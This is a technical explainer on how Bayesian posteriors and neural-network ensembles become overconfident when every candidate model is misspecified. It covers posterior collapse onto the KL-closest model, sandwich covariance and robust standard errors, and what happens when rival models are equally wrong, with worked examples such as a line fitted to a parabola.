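# Overconfidence of Bayesian posteriors and model ensembles when every candidate model is wrong

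## What a posterior and an ensemble assume

A Bayesian posterior is a probability distribution over candidate models, given the data seen so far. An ensemble is a group of models trained separately on the same task so that their predictions can be averaged and compared. Both estimate how uncertain a prediction is from how much the plausible models disagree about it, so the stated uncertainty is small when those models give nearly the same prediction.

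The stated uncertainty of a posterior or an ensemble is misleading if every candidate model lacks the mechanism that produced the data. More data then bring the candidates together on the same wrong answer, so the stated uncertainty shrinks while the error remains. This condition is common. Jewson (2026) writes in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that Bayesian practitioners hardly ever have a model that exactly matches how their data arose. In practice, the main concerns are how large the resulting error is and whether the stated uncertainty reflects it at all.

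### The posterior

The model class is the set of candidate models that a method can choose among or average over. Take a coin and three candidates, which put the probability of heads, θ, at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75. The prior p(θ) is the weight of each candidate before any data, here one third. The likelihood p(D | θ) is the probability that a candidate gives to the data D that in fact occurred. Suppose four tosses come up heads, heads, tails, heads. The candidate 0.75 gives this sequence a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.105. For the candidate 0.5 the figure is 0.0625, and for 0.25 it is about 0.012. Bayes' rule multiplies each prior weight by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

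$$p(\theta \mid D) = \frac{p(\theta)\, p(D \mid \theta)}{\sum_{\theta'} p(\theta')\, p(D \mid \theta')}$$

The posterior weights are 0.587 for the candidate 0.75, 0.348 for 0.5 and 0.065 for 0.25. When θ is continuous, like the weights of a neural network, an integral replaces the sum.

The predictive distribution is the average of the candidates' forecasts, with the posterior as weights:

$$p(y \mid D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid D)$$

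For the next toss it gives heads a probability of 0.63, a value that none of the three candidates holds.

A credible interval is a range [a, b] that holds a stated share of the posterior probability, for instance

$$\sum_{a \le \theta \le b} p(\theta \mid D) \ge 0.9$$

The range from 0.5 to 0.75 qualifies, since it holds 93%. Coverage is a different quantity. It is how often, over repeated datasets, the interval I(D) contains the value that it is meant to contain:

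$$C(\theta) = \Pr\big(\theta \in I(D) \;\big|\; D \text{ comes from } \theta\big)$$

A credible interval is calculated from one dataset and assumes that the model is correct, whereas coverage is how often the procedure's intervals would contain the true value over repeated datasets. Heinrich, Blocker and colleagues (2004) give a small example from particle physics in *Interval estimation in the presence of nuisance parameters. 1. Bayesian approach*. An experiment counts events that follow a Poisson distribution with an unknown mean, and the prior on the mean is flat. The 90% upper limit on the mean is 2.30 after a count of zero and 3.89 after a count of one. If the true mean is just below 3.89, only a count of zero gives a limit that is too low, and coverage is 98%. If it is just above 3.89, a count of one also gives a limit that is too low, and coverage drops to 90%, the lowest it gets in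 this example. They also prove that, in general, coverage averaged over the prior equals the stated level.

The theorem assumes that the data come from the likelihood in use. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (2020) points out that coverage can be arbitrarily far from the stated level when they don't. For example, if the coin's true probability of heads is 0.9, an interval whose endpoints are candidates no higher than 0.75 never contains it, so the interval's coverage is zero.

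Log loss scores a forecast by the probability that it gave to the outcome that occurred, −ln p(y). The forecast of 0.63 for heads costs 0.46 if heads comes up and 1.00 if tails does. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) is the expected extra log loss from forecasting with a model q instead of the true distribution p:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{y} p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. *DEUP* (Lahlou, Jain and colleagues, 2021) uses it to measure how much a classifier has yet to learn, because under log loss the divergence equals the gap between the classifier's expected loss and the lowest expected loss any predictor could reach. For the coin with a true probability of 0.9, the divergence is 0.07 for the candidate 0.75, 0.37 for 0.5 and 0.95 for 0.25. The candidate 0.75 is therefore the KL-closest, or pseudo-true,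 model, and the posterior settles on it as the tosses accumulate.

### The ensemble

Nobody can compute the exact posterior over the weights of a large neural network, so many practitioners train an ensemble instead. The usual method comes from *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016), which trains several copies of one architecture, five by default. Each copy starts from its own random weights, goes through the full training set in its own random order, and is trained to minimise a score such as log loss. The ensemble's forecast is the unweighted average of its members' forecasts. Bagging, an older method, trains each member on its own resample of the data, drawn with replacement. A resample contains about 63% of the distinct data points on average, and bagging made the results worse in the paper's experiments.

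An ensemble's spread is the variation among its members' predictions for one input. The case for reading it as uncertainty is that, as Lahlou and colleagues explain, if several networks all fit the data but still differ at some input, the data have not settled the answer there. Every fitted curve has to pass close to the same values near the training points, but nothing holds the curves together far from those points, so they tend to fan out. *World Models* (2026), a survey of systems that learn to predict their surroundings, describes an exploration method called Plan2Explore that uses this idea by rewarding an agent for reaching states where the ensemble's predictions differ most.

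When the outcome is a number, each member m supplies a mean μₘ and a variance σₘ² for a given input. The variance of the averaged forecast then splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(y) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \sigma_m^2}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} (\mu_m - \bar{\mu})^2}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

Here μ̄ is the average of the members' means. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty comes from not knowing the right model. Suppose five members forecast tomorrow's temperature with means of 18, 19, 20, 21 and 22 degrees and variances of 3, 4, 4, 4 and 5. The mean of the variances is 4 and the variance of the means is 2, so the total variance is 6, which gives a standard deviation of about 2.4 degrees. For classification, entropy replaces variance. If two members give an event probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1,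 the average probability is 0.5, which has an entropy of 0.69. The members' own entropies average 0.33, and the difference of 0.37 counts as epistemic.

The aleatoric and epistemic labels warrant some caution. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, call the split a modelling convention, because the same variation can fall under either term depending on the model class and the input features. For example, if the temperature models have no input for wind direction, the effect of the wind looks like noise. Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025) stress in *Position* that an error shared by all members never enters the epistemic term.

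Researchers disagree about whether an ensemble is a kind of posterior sample. Gillis and Trappenberg report the view that it is, because members trained from different random starts end in different regions of good fit and so represent separate peaks of the posterior. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) gives a counterexample. In a linear model with more weights than data points, the data fix only some combinations of the weights, and gradient training leaves the rest where the random start put them. The spread in those directions comes only from the random starts, whose scale the programmer chose. Drawing the starts from the prior and tying each member to its own draw does yield posterior samples, but the usual recipe does neither. It seems safest to treat ensemble spread as a signal whose scale still needs to be checked against real errors.

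### Misspecification and other causes of overconfidence

Jewson defines a model class as correctly specified if it contains the distribution that generated the data, and as misspecified otherwise. Lahlou and colleagues apply the idea to predictors, where misspecification means that the best possible predictor lies outside the set the learner searches. They argue that this can happen even with large neural networks, which can approximate almost any function, because the prior, early stopping and a finite computing budget restrict the functions that training reaches in practice. They illustrate the effect of misspecification with a Gaussian process, a Bayesian method that puts a distribution over curves. When they fitted it to points on either side of a gap, its error band failed to enclose the true curve inside the gap. With five further points, the standard deviation fell to almost zero everywhere.

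Overconfidence can also come from a poor computation of the posterior. Variational methods replace the exact posterior with a simpler distribution, which is often too narrow because it covers only one of several peaks. These methods can also overstate uncertainty. In *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*, Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) analysed linear regression with an approximation that ignores correlations between parameters. It understated the variance of the parameters but, on average, overstated the predictive variance for test points from the training distribution. Better computation fixes these errors, but if the model is misspecified, it only gives a closer approximation to the wrong posterior.

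A bad prior is another possible cause, and here more data usually help. Bayes' rule for two candidates, in logarithms, shows why:

$$\ln \frac{p(\theta_1 \mid D)}{p(\theta_2 \mid D)} = \ln \frac{p(\theta_1)}{p(\theta_2)} + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{p(y_i \mid \theta_1)}{p(y_i \mid \theta_2)}$$

The prior contributes one term to the log posterior, while every observation adds another. Suppose the true coin has θ = 0.75, but the prior favours 0.5 over 0.75 by a thousand to one. The natural log of those odds is 6.9. Each toss reduces it by 0.13 on average, so it takes about 53 tosses to make the odds even.

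If the true value is 0.9 and the prior weights are equal, the sum still grows, but it compares only the candidates in the class. After 100 tosses with 90 heads, the odds for 0.75 over 0.5 are about seven trillion to one. The predictive distribution gives heads a probability of 0.75, and another thousand tosses would not change it, because every update uses the same wrong likelihood.

*Generalized Variational Inference* (2019) gives two qualifications to the argument that a prior's influence fades as data accumulate. The prior has to give the truth some weight, since giving it none in effect removes it from the model class. The argument also applies in the limit of unlimited data, and real datasets are finite. The weights in a Bayesian neural network are numerous and have no interpretation, so people typically put a standard normal prior on each one for convenience. With few data, that choice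 can outweigh the evidence.

The remaining cause is a change of distribution after training. A model may be accurate on the inputs that the training distribution can produce, called its support, and fail on other inputs. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) reports a test on satellite images in which a standard recalibration, which rescales the model's confidence by one number, was fitted only to clean images. On images with heavy cloud, the calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.400 before recalibration and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly. The direction of the error also depends on the models. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that recent networks were underconfident on familiar data and better calibrated under shift. Recalibration became less effective as the shift grew and in extreme cases made calibration worse. Overconfidence on new inputs therefore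 doesn't prove misspecification, though shift and misspecification can easily affect the same system.

### When spread measures error

Spread among candidates measures distance from the truth only if the truth is among the candidates or the candidates err independently. In the first case, with a sound prior and an exact computation, the posterior variance equals the expected squared distance between the truth and the posterior mean. In the second case, each member's prediction is the truth plus an independent error, with no bias shared across members. The differences between members then show how large the errors are, and averaging the predictions cancels much of the error. For the five temperature forecasts, the average would typically be off by about 0.7 degrees. If all five were shifted 6 degrees too cold because none of them uses wind as an input, the differences between them and the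 stated uncertainty would stay the same.

Ensemble members that share an architecture and a training set are unlikely to err independently. *Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026), on networks that stand in for engineering simulations, warns that highly correlated members give narrow uncertainty estimates even when their common prediction is inaccurate. *Wrong Together* (2026) reports that 58% of the error variance was common to all the simulators in a set that predicts how people in different countries answer questions. That figure is specific to one application, but a shared error of this size is too large to leave out of an interval.

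Averaging does offer some protection. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues argue that a Bayesian average eventually selects the single best candidate, whereas an ensemble keeps combining its members and can do better when the truth is not among the candidates. This holds for a coin with θ = 0.6, because a mixture of 0.5 and 0.75 can reach that value, but no mixture of the three candidates can reach 0.9.

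Anyone judging or repairing an uncertainty estimate from a posterior or an ensemble first needs to find out where the posterior will settle and how narrow it will be. The next steps are to compare rival models that are all wrong, interpret the ensemble's spread, and test the estimate on data from the training distribution. If the tests reveal a fault, possible repairs include choosing how strongly the data should count, setting the temperature of a Bayesian neural network (which controls how sharp its posterior is), and keeping the posterior wide, either by adding terms for what the model leaves out or by using targets that score the predictions directly. Data from the training distribution can't reveal some of the errors that models share, so the user has to decide what these could be before using the estimate to limit the risk of an action. How far to rely on any of these steps depends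 on the evidence for it.

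## Working out where the posterior will settle and how narrow it will be

A posterior settles on the model closest to the truth in KL divergence, so anyone who can write down a plausible version of the truth can calculate where the posterior will settle before collecting any data. Its width needs a separate calculation. When every candidate model is wrong, the width is usually the wrong margin of error even for the KL-closest model, and it does not measure how far that model is from the truth.

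### Why the posterior collapses

Take the KL-closest model q\* and any other candidate q. Each observation adds a term ln q\*(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ) to their log posterior odds. If p is the true distribution, the expected value of one term is

$$\mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln \frac{q^*(y)}{q(y)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln \frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right] - \mathbb{E}_p\left[\ln \frac{p(y)}{q^*(y)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) - \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q^*) = \Delta$$

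By the law of large numbers, the average of many independent terms approaches their expected value. After n observations the odds are therefore roughly

$$\ln \frac{p(q^* \mid D)}{p(q \mid D)} \approx \ln \frac{p(q^*)}{p(q)} + n\Delta$$

If q\* is closer to the truth than every other candidate, Δ is positive for each of the others, and their weights relative to q\* shrink roughly like e^(−nΔ). The random part of the sum also grows, but only like √n, so nΔ eventually exceeds it. Almost all posterior samples then lie near q\* and give nearly the same prediction.

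Only the difference between the two divergences enters the odds. If the best candidate has a divergence of 5 and the next best has 5.1, the posterior collapses about as fast as it would with divergences of 0 and 0.1. The smallest divergence, which measures how wrong the best candidate is, cancels out, so the posterior's width does not measure misspecification.

Berk (1966) proved an early general result in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*. Under certain conditions, the posterior eventually stays within a set of parameter values that depends on the model, the values the prior allows and the true distribution. The set can contain more than one point, and the posterior may then never settle. In *Consistency a Posteriori*, Berk (1970) gave conditions under which the posterior collapses to a single point. Mild assumptions are enough for this in exponential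 models, which include the normal, the Poisson and the coin toss.

The law of large numbers compares two candidates at a time. A class of curves or densities has infinitely many, and some poor candidate among them might fit any given sample by luck. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved that the posterior still concentrates on the KL-closest model if two main conditions hold:

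- The prior gives enough weight to candidates whose expected log loss is nearly as low as that of the KL-closest model.
- The class is not too complex for the amount of data. The proof divides the candidates into groups and uses a statistical test to tell each group from the KL-closest model. Each test's chance of error falls exponentially with n, so the number of groups must not grow faster than that.

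They also assume that the smallest divergence is finite, which fails if, for example, every candidate gives zero probability to something that does happen. On their rough reading of the theorem, the posterior approaches the KL-closest model at the best rate possible for a class of that complexity. The speed of convergence is therefore no sign of whether the class is correct.

The theorem concerns the distributions that the candidates describe, rather than their parameters. In a neural network, swapping two hidden units changes the weights but not the function the network computes, so no single set of weights is closest to the truth. The posterior can therefore stay spread over many equivalent settings of the weights while the forecasts converge.

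### A straight line fitted to a parabola

Suppose that y = x² plus normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that the inputs x are uniform on the interval from 0 to 1. The model class consists of straight lines a + bx with normal noise of standard deviation s, and the data determine a, b and s together. Apart from a constant, the expected log loss of a candidate is

$$\ln s + \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(y - a - bx)^2\right]}{2s^2}$$

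The KL-closest line therefore has the smallest mean squared error, and its s² equals that error. It is the least-squares line for unlimited data:

$$b = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, x^2)}{\mathrm{Var}(x)} = \frac{1/4 - 1/6}{1/12} = 1, \qquad a = \mathbb{E}[x^2] - b\,\mathbb{E}[x] = \frac{1}{3} - \frac{1}{2} = -\frac{1}{6}$$

So the posterior settles on y = x − 1/6. The gap between the parabola and this line is x² − x + 1/6, and its mean square over the interval is 1/180, or 0.0056. The fitted noise variance includes this error from the missing curvature as well as the true noise variance of 0.01, so s² = 0.0156 and s = 0.125.

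A rival line shows the collapse at work. At x = 0 the truth is 0, and y = x − 0.15 comes slightly closer to it than y = x − 1/6 does. With the same s, the difference in divergence is

$$\Delta = \frac{(1/6 - 0.15)^2}{2 \times 0.0156} = 0.0089$$

At n = 100 the expected log odds against the rival are 0.89, with random variation of about 1.3 either way, so the data hardly separate the two lines. At n = 10,000 the expected log odds are 89, with variation of about 13. Log odds of 89 are odds of e⁸⁹, or more than 10³⁸ to one. The rival then has almost no posterior weight because it is worse on average over the interval, even though it is better at x = 0.

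The width comes from the usual formula for linear regression. With a nearly flat prior, the posterior standard deviation of the line's height at x is

$$\mathrm{sd}(x) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}} \sqrt{1 + \frac{(x - 1/2)^2}{1/12}}$$

where 1/2 is the mean of the inputs and 1/12 their variance. At x = 0 the second square root equals 2, so at n = 100 the standard deviation is 2 × 0.125/10, or 0.025. The line is wrong by 0.167 there, which is about 7 standard deviations. At x = 2 the square root equals 5.29 and the error is 4 − 1.83 = 2.17.

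| | x = 0 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True height | 0 | 4 |
| Height of the KL-closest line | −0.167 | 1.83 |
| Error | 0.167 | 2.17 |
| Posterior standard deviation, n = 100 | 0.025 | 0.066 |
| Error in standard deviations, n = 100 | 7 | 33 |
| Posterior standard deviation, n = 10,000 | 0.0025 | 0.0066 |
| Error in standard deviations, n = 10,000 | 67 | 330 |

A hundred times more data makes the posterior ten times narrower but doesn't change the error. The posterior widens outside the training interval, but not enough: from x = 0 to x = 2, its standard deviation grows by a factor of 2.6, while the error grows by a factor of 13. The extra width reflects only the variation among straight lines that fit the data, so it doesn't account for curvature.

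By the same arithmetic, a slightly wrong model is harmless until the dataset is large enough to make it overconfident. If the error at some input is B and the posterior standard deviation is c/√n, a 95% interval around the KL-closest line excludes the truth once n exceeds (1.96c/B)². For the parabola at x = 0, that is about 9 observations. If the truth were y = x + 0.01x², B would be only 0.0017, and the interval would still include the truth at 50,000 observations.

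These intervals describe uncertainty about the line's height. Forecast intervals for y also include the fitted noise, which makes them look better calibrated. At n = 10,000 the 95% forecast interval at x = 0 runs from −0.41 to 0.08 and contains 78% of the outcomes. Averaged over all inputs between 0 and 1, such intervals contain the stated 95%, because the fitted noise is too large at some inputs and too small at others. At x = 2 the interval runs from 1.59 to 2.08, while the outcomes lie around 4.

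For models without a convenient formula, the analyst can estimate where the posterior will settle by simulating a very large dataset from a suspected truth and fitting the model class to it by maximum likelihood. The analyst then compares the fitted model with that truth at the inputs that matter. The answer holds only for that suspected truth, so trying several is worthwhile.

The KL-closest model can also be a poor summary of the data. As Jewson points out, log loss grows without limit as the probability a model gives an outcome approaches zero, so a few outliers can move the KL-closest parameter a long way. If a faulty sensor added 10 to one reading in a hundred, the line would settle 0.1 higher everywhere.

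### What determines the posterior's width

By the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, the posterior for a correct, smooth model with a fixed number of parameters approaches a normal distribution as the sample grows, with a width that matches the sampling error of the maximum-likelihood estimate. This result is the main justification for treating a 95% credible interval as if it had 95% coverage.

Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the theorem to wrong models. Write θ\* for the KL-closest parameter value and θ̂ for the maximum-likelihood estimate from n observations. Two matrices matter, both averages over the true distribution:

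$$H = -\mathbb{E}_p\left[\nabla^2 \ln p(y \mid \theta^*)\right], \qquad J = \mathbb{E}_p\left[\nabla \ln p(y \mid \theta^*)\, \nabla \ln p(y \mid \theta^*)^{\top}\right]$$

H measures how sharply the expected log-likelihood curves at its peak. J measures how much the slope of the log-likelihood at θ\* varies from one observation to the next. The misspecified theorem states that

$$\sup_B \left| \Pr(\theta \in B \mid D) - N\!\left(B;\ \hat\theta,\ \tfrac{1}{n}H^{-1}\right) \right| \to 0$$

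As n grows, the largest difference, over all sets B, between the probabilities that the posterior and this normal distribution give to B goes to zero. The conditions resemble those for a correct model. The KL-closest parameter must be unique and lie inside the parameter space, the prior density must be continuous and positive around it, and the log-likelihood must be smooth enough there. The data must also be able to rule out distant parameter values, so that the posterior narrows at the rate 1/√n.

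The centre θ̂ varies from dataset to dataset, and its own spread is different:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat\theta) \approx \frac{1}{n} H^{-1} J H^{-1}$$

This is the sandwich covariance, named for the J between two copies of H⁻¹. The sum of the n slopes at θ\* has covariance nJ. The total slope is zero at the estimate θ̂, and dividing the sum by the total curvature nH gives the step from θ\* to θ̂. The posterior's width depends only on the curvature. In a correct model J = H, so the sandwich reduces to H⁻¹ and the two widths agree. In a wrong model they generally differ, and more data do not remove the difference.

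An example from the same paper makes the difference concrete. The model is a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, while the data have mean zero and standard deviation σ. Here θ\* = 0, H = 1 and J = σ². A 95% credible interval extends 1.96/√n either side of the sample mean, but the sample mean itself varies with a standard deviation of σ/√n. Coverage of the true mean is therefore

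$$\Pr\left(|Z| < \frac{1.96}{\sigma}\right), \qquad Z \sim N(0, 1)$$

The 95% interval's coverage is 67% at σ = 2 and 16% at σ = 10. At σ = 0.5 it is 99.99%, so the interval is wider than it needs to be. None of these figures depends on n. Misspecification can therefore cause underconfidence as well as overconfidence about the KL-closest parameter. In this case, estimating the variance from the data would fix both.

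*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) replaces the earlier smoothness assumptions with concavity of the log-likelihood and log prior, and treats separately the case where the prior excludes the best parameter value. The coin from the previous section illustrates that case if the prior now allows every θ from 0.25 to 0.75 and the true value is 0.9. The posterior concentrates near 0.75 and is no longer approximately normal. After 1,000 tosses its typical distance from 0.75 is about 0.001, whereas H⁻¹ would suggest a standard deviation of 0.018. The width shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a posterior pressed against a limit of its prior becomes overconfident even faster.

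*Bernstein - von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (Bochkina, 2022) reports a finite-sample version of the theorem in which the error of the normal approximation is small if p³/n is small, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of observations. A network with a million weights would need far more than 10¹⁸ observations to meet this condition. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, but the theorem does not directly guarantee the width of a neural network's posterior.

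Wang and Blei (2019), in *Variational Bayes under Model Misspecification*, proved that variational approximations that treat the parameters as independent settle on the same point as the exact posterior. In the limit the exact posterior puts all its weight on θ\*, so it has no correlations that the approximation could leave out. Before the limit, the approximation's width can differ from the exact posterior's, because its covariance is diagonal and the inverse of that covariance has the same diagonal as H. For the fitted line, this halves the standard deviation at x = 0, so at n = 100 the error there is about 13 standard deviations instead of 7.

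Wang and Blei also compared the forecast error caused by the approximation with the error caused by using a wrong model. The approximation error vanishes as data accumulate, but the misspecification error generally remains.

### Replacing the posterior width with the sandwich

Müller (2013), in *Risk of Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models, and the Sandwich Covariance Matrix*, argues for discarding the posterior's width. He replaces the posterior with an artificial one, a normal distribution centred on θ̂ with the sandwich covariance. When the sample is large, decisions about θ\* based on this distribution generally have a lower expected loss over repeated datasets than decisions based on the original posterior. This is because the sandwich covariance describes how far θ̂ tends to fall from θ\*, so the decisions are suited to the errors that actually occur.

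In the earlier normal model with σ = 2, someone choosing a level a for the mean θ\* might face a loss of 19 for each unit by which a falls short and 1 for each unit of excess. The best choice is then the 95th percentile of the distribution for θ\*, which is 1.64/√n above the sample mean under the ordinary posterior and 3.29/√n above it under the sandwich. Over repeated datasets the expected losses are 6.3/√n and 4.1/√n respectively, so using the ordinary posterior raises the expected loss by about half. With a symmetric loss, the best choice under both distributions would be the sample mean, so switching to the sandwich would not reduce the expected loss.

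Bochkina notes that, when the true model is unknown, the sandwich variance is the lowest that an unbiased estimator of θ\* can have in a regular model. A narrower interval that still has its stated coverage would require more knowledge of the true model.

The sandwich is now fairly easy to compute. Luo and Ji (2026), in *Robust Standard Errors for Bayesian Posterior Functionals via the Infinitesimal Jackknife*, tested a method that needs only one run of Markov chain Monte Carlo, the standard technique for drawing samples from a posterior. The method estimates how much the posterior mean of a quantity g would move if one observation counted slightly more. For observation i, this influence is

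$$I_i = n\, \mathrm{Cov}\big(\ln p(y_i \mid \theta),\ g(\theta)\big)$$

where the covariance runs over the posterior samples. The standard deviation of the n influences, divided by √n, gives the robust standard error. The main alternative is the bootstrap, which resamples the data and refits the model each time.

In Luo and Ji's first experiment, g was an indirect effect, the product of the effect of X on M and the effect of M on Y. The model assumed normal noise of constant size, while the simulated noise had heavy tails and grew with the inputs. They drew 400 datasets at each of three sample sizes and counted how often a 95% interval contained the average estimate over all the datasets. Intervals based on the posterior standard deviation contained it 71% of the time at n = 200 and 58% at n = 1,000. The robust intervals contained it between 92% and 94% of the time. When the model was correct,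 both kinds of interval contained it close to 95% of the time.

Although the robust intervals had better coverage, the robust standard errors were still on average 32% to 51% smaller than the actual variation between datasets, and the bootstrap standard errors were too small by about as much. Luo and Ji attribute this to rare datasets with extreme observations, which inflate the overall variation but affect few intervals. The robust intervals did somewhat worse for a ratio that measures how much of the variance group membership explains. Their coverage there was 89% to 92%, compared with 83% to 85% for the ordinary intervals. Still, for a model that is wrong mainly about its noise, the method takes little computation and is clearly better than the posterior standard deviation.

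### What a sandwich interval covers

A sandwich interval is designed to cover θ\*. That was a sensible target in Luo and Ji's first experiment, because the true averages did follow straight lines and only the noise was wrong. The line fitted to a parabola is wrong about the average itself. At x = 0 and n = 100, the sandwich standard error is 0.027, compared with 0.025 for the posterior, so the truth is 6.2 standard errors away instead of 6.7. At n = 10,000 it is 62 away instead of 67. At x = 2 the truth is 30 sandwich standard errors away at n = 100 and 300 away at n = 10,000. The sandwich interval has the right coverage for the height of the KL-closest line, but it shrinks around that height as n grows and leaves the truth outside.

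The 2012 chapter *On the So-Called “Huber Sandwich Estimator” and “Robust Standard Errors”* makes this objection in general terms. The sandwich adds little when the model is nearly correct, because the usual standard errors are then nearly correct too. If the model is seriously wrong, the sandwich may fix the variance, but the parameter is probably meaningless except as a description of the data. This is a strong argument against using the sandwich as evidence that a conclusion is robust, but it is weaker for cases like Luo and Ji's, where the noise was far from the assumed form and the parameter kept its meaning.

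Even as a description, the KL-closest line depends on the distribution of the inputs. Buja, Brown and colleagues (2019) point out in *Models as Approximations I* that an analyst therefore can't treat the inputs as fixed when the truth is nonlinear. With inputs uniform from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1, the best line for the same parabola is y = 2x − 2/3. Two laboratories that study the curve over these two ranges would report slopes of 1 and 2, each with a tiny standard error.

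Random inputs also explain why the sandwich is slightly wider than the posterior in this example. Each new sample has its own mix of inputs, which tilts the best-fitting line a little. Choosing evenly spaced inputs and reusing them every time would remove that variation, and the standard error at x = 0 and n = 100 would be 0.020. The posterior and the sandwich would then both be too wide. *Model-robust regression and a Bayesian “sandwich” estimator* describes a Bayesian method whose uncertainty estimates have better sampling properties than the sandwich when the inputs are fixed and the truth is nonlinear. The method still estimates a linear summary of the curve.

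### When the KL-closest model is worth knowing

The KL-closest model is a good target if it gives the right value for the quantity of interest despite the misspecification. Kleijn and van der Vaart's 2006 paper shows that, under certain conditions, a Bayesian regression with a flexible prior over curves and an assumption of normal noise will find the true curve even if the noise isn't normal. The estimate of the average is then right in the limit, and only the posterior's width needs correcting.

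It is also a good target for forecasting when future inputs come from the training distribution, because by definition no other single member of the class has a lower average log loss. For inputs between 0 and 1, the line's typical forecast error is 0.125, compared with 0.1 for someone who knows the parabola, a difference many users could accept. The slope of 1 is also informative, since it equals the parabola's average slope over the interval. None of this helps with forecasts at x = 2, which is outside that interval.

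Decisions that depend on a quantity the data don't measure are harder to justify. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (Andrews, Barnhard and Carlson, 2024) discusses a government that sets a subsidy for a treatment, where the best subsidy equals the treatment's average effect on everyone. Under suitable assumptions, a common estimate from natural experiments recovers the average effect among people whose treatment the experiment changed. If the treatment affects other people differently, even a precise estimate of this average can lead to the wrong subsidy.

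To isolate the problem, Andrews and colleagues suppose that the distribution of the data is known exactly, as if the sample were unlimited. They measure misfit by a weighted squared distance instead of the KL divergence, and consider a Bayesian with a prior over both the true parameter and how the model fails. The posterior concentrates on the best-fitting value only if the prior treats misspecification as negligible. Even after the data show that no parameter value fits, the Bayesian must still assume that the failure is as small as the data allow. Small changes to the prior remove the concentration, so Andrews and colleagues conclude that the best-fitting value is relevant to decisions only in special cases.

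They also propose an interval for the true parameter, centred on the best-fitting value, with a width proportional to the square root of the smallest misfit that any parameter value achieves. That misfit is a property of the population, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows. A more familiar approach is to set an upper limit on the misfit and keep every parameter value whose misfit is below it. In their setting, that range becomes narrower as the model fits worse, because the misfit of even the best-fitting value gets closer to the limit.

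Their interval is guaranteed to cover the truth at the stated rate on average over priors that treat all directions of misspecification alike, so an analyst who expects the model to fail in a particular direction should not rely on it. The method also needs more conditions for the model to satisfy than the model has parameters. If the two numbers are equal, the model fits perfectly and the misfit is zero, however wrong the model is. But the interval does respond to evidence of misfit, whereas intervals based on the posterior standard deviation or the sandwich estimator do not respond in a way that keeps the truth inside them.

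## Comparing rival models when all of them are wrong

A posterior concentrates on the KL-closest model because the log odds in that model's favour grow by Δ per observation on average. Researchers often compare a few separate models, such as rival economic theories or rival family trees for a group of species. If two of these are equally far from the truth, Δ is zero. With enough data, the posterior then gives nearly all its weight to one of the two at random, even though a probability of about one half for each would seem reasonable.

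### A fair coin and two biased candidates

In an example from van Ommen (2015), in *Better predictions when models are wrong or underspecified*, the candidates put the probability of heads at 0.2 and 0.8, with equal prior weights, and the coin is fair. Both candidates have a KL divergence of 0.22 from the truth. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.8 by 0.8/0.2 = 4, and each tail divides them by 4. After n tosses with h heads,

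$$\ln \frac{p(0.8 \mid D)}{p(0.2 \mid D)} = (2h - n) \ln 4$$

The log odds follow a random walk, moving up or down by ln 4, or 1.39, with equal probability on each toss. Their average stays at zero, but their standard deviation after n tosses is 1.39√n, which is about 14 after 100 tosses and 139 after 10,000. However large n is, the log odds need only exceed ln 99, or 4.6, for the posterior probability to exceed 99%.

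One candidate has over 99% of the posterior when the gap between heads and tails exceeds 4.6/1.39, or about 3.3. The gap is always even when n is even, so it must be at least four. After 100 tosses, only 49, 50 or 51 heads leave both candidates below 99%. These outcomes have probabilities of 0.078, 0.080 and 0.078, which sum to 0.236, so one candidate has over 99% of the posterior in about 76% of datasets. After 10,000 tosses, only 4,999, 5,000 or 5,001 heads leave both below 99%. Each has a probability of 0.008, so one candidate exceeds 99% in about 98% of datasets.

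Suppose two analysts each toss this coin 10,000 times. In nearly half of such pairs, one will be over 99% sure of 0.2 and the other over 99% sure of 0.8. Their forecasts suffer too. Equal weights would give heads a probability of 0.5, which is exactly right, whereas the collapsed posterior forecasts 0.2 or 0.8 and pays an extra log loss of 0.22 per toss. (Stacking, which weights models by the forecast of their mixture, would keep both candidates here.)

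### The coin flip as a general result

Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, proved that the same thing happens in general. They call two models equally wrong if the best-fitting version of each has the same KL divergence from the truth and that divergence is above zero. The models are distinct if those best-fitting versions make different predictions. For two equally wrong, distinct models with the same number of parameters, as n grows,

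$$p(m_1 \mid D) \to \begin{cases} 1 & \text{with probability } 1/2 \\ 0 & \text{with probability } 1/2 \end{cases}$$

The posterior probability therefore goes to 0 or 1, as if by a coin flip, and does not converge to one half. This can happen even when the models have free parameters. In one example, the data are normal with variance 1 and both models estimate the mean, but one fixes the variance at 4 and the other at 0.39. These two values are equally wrong, and the posterior again goes to 0 or 1.

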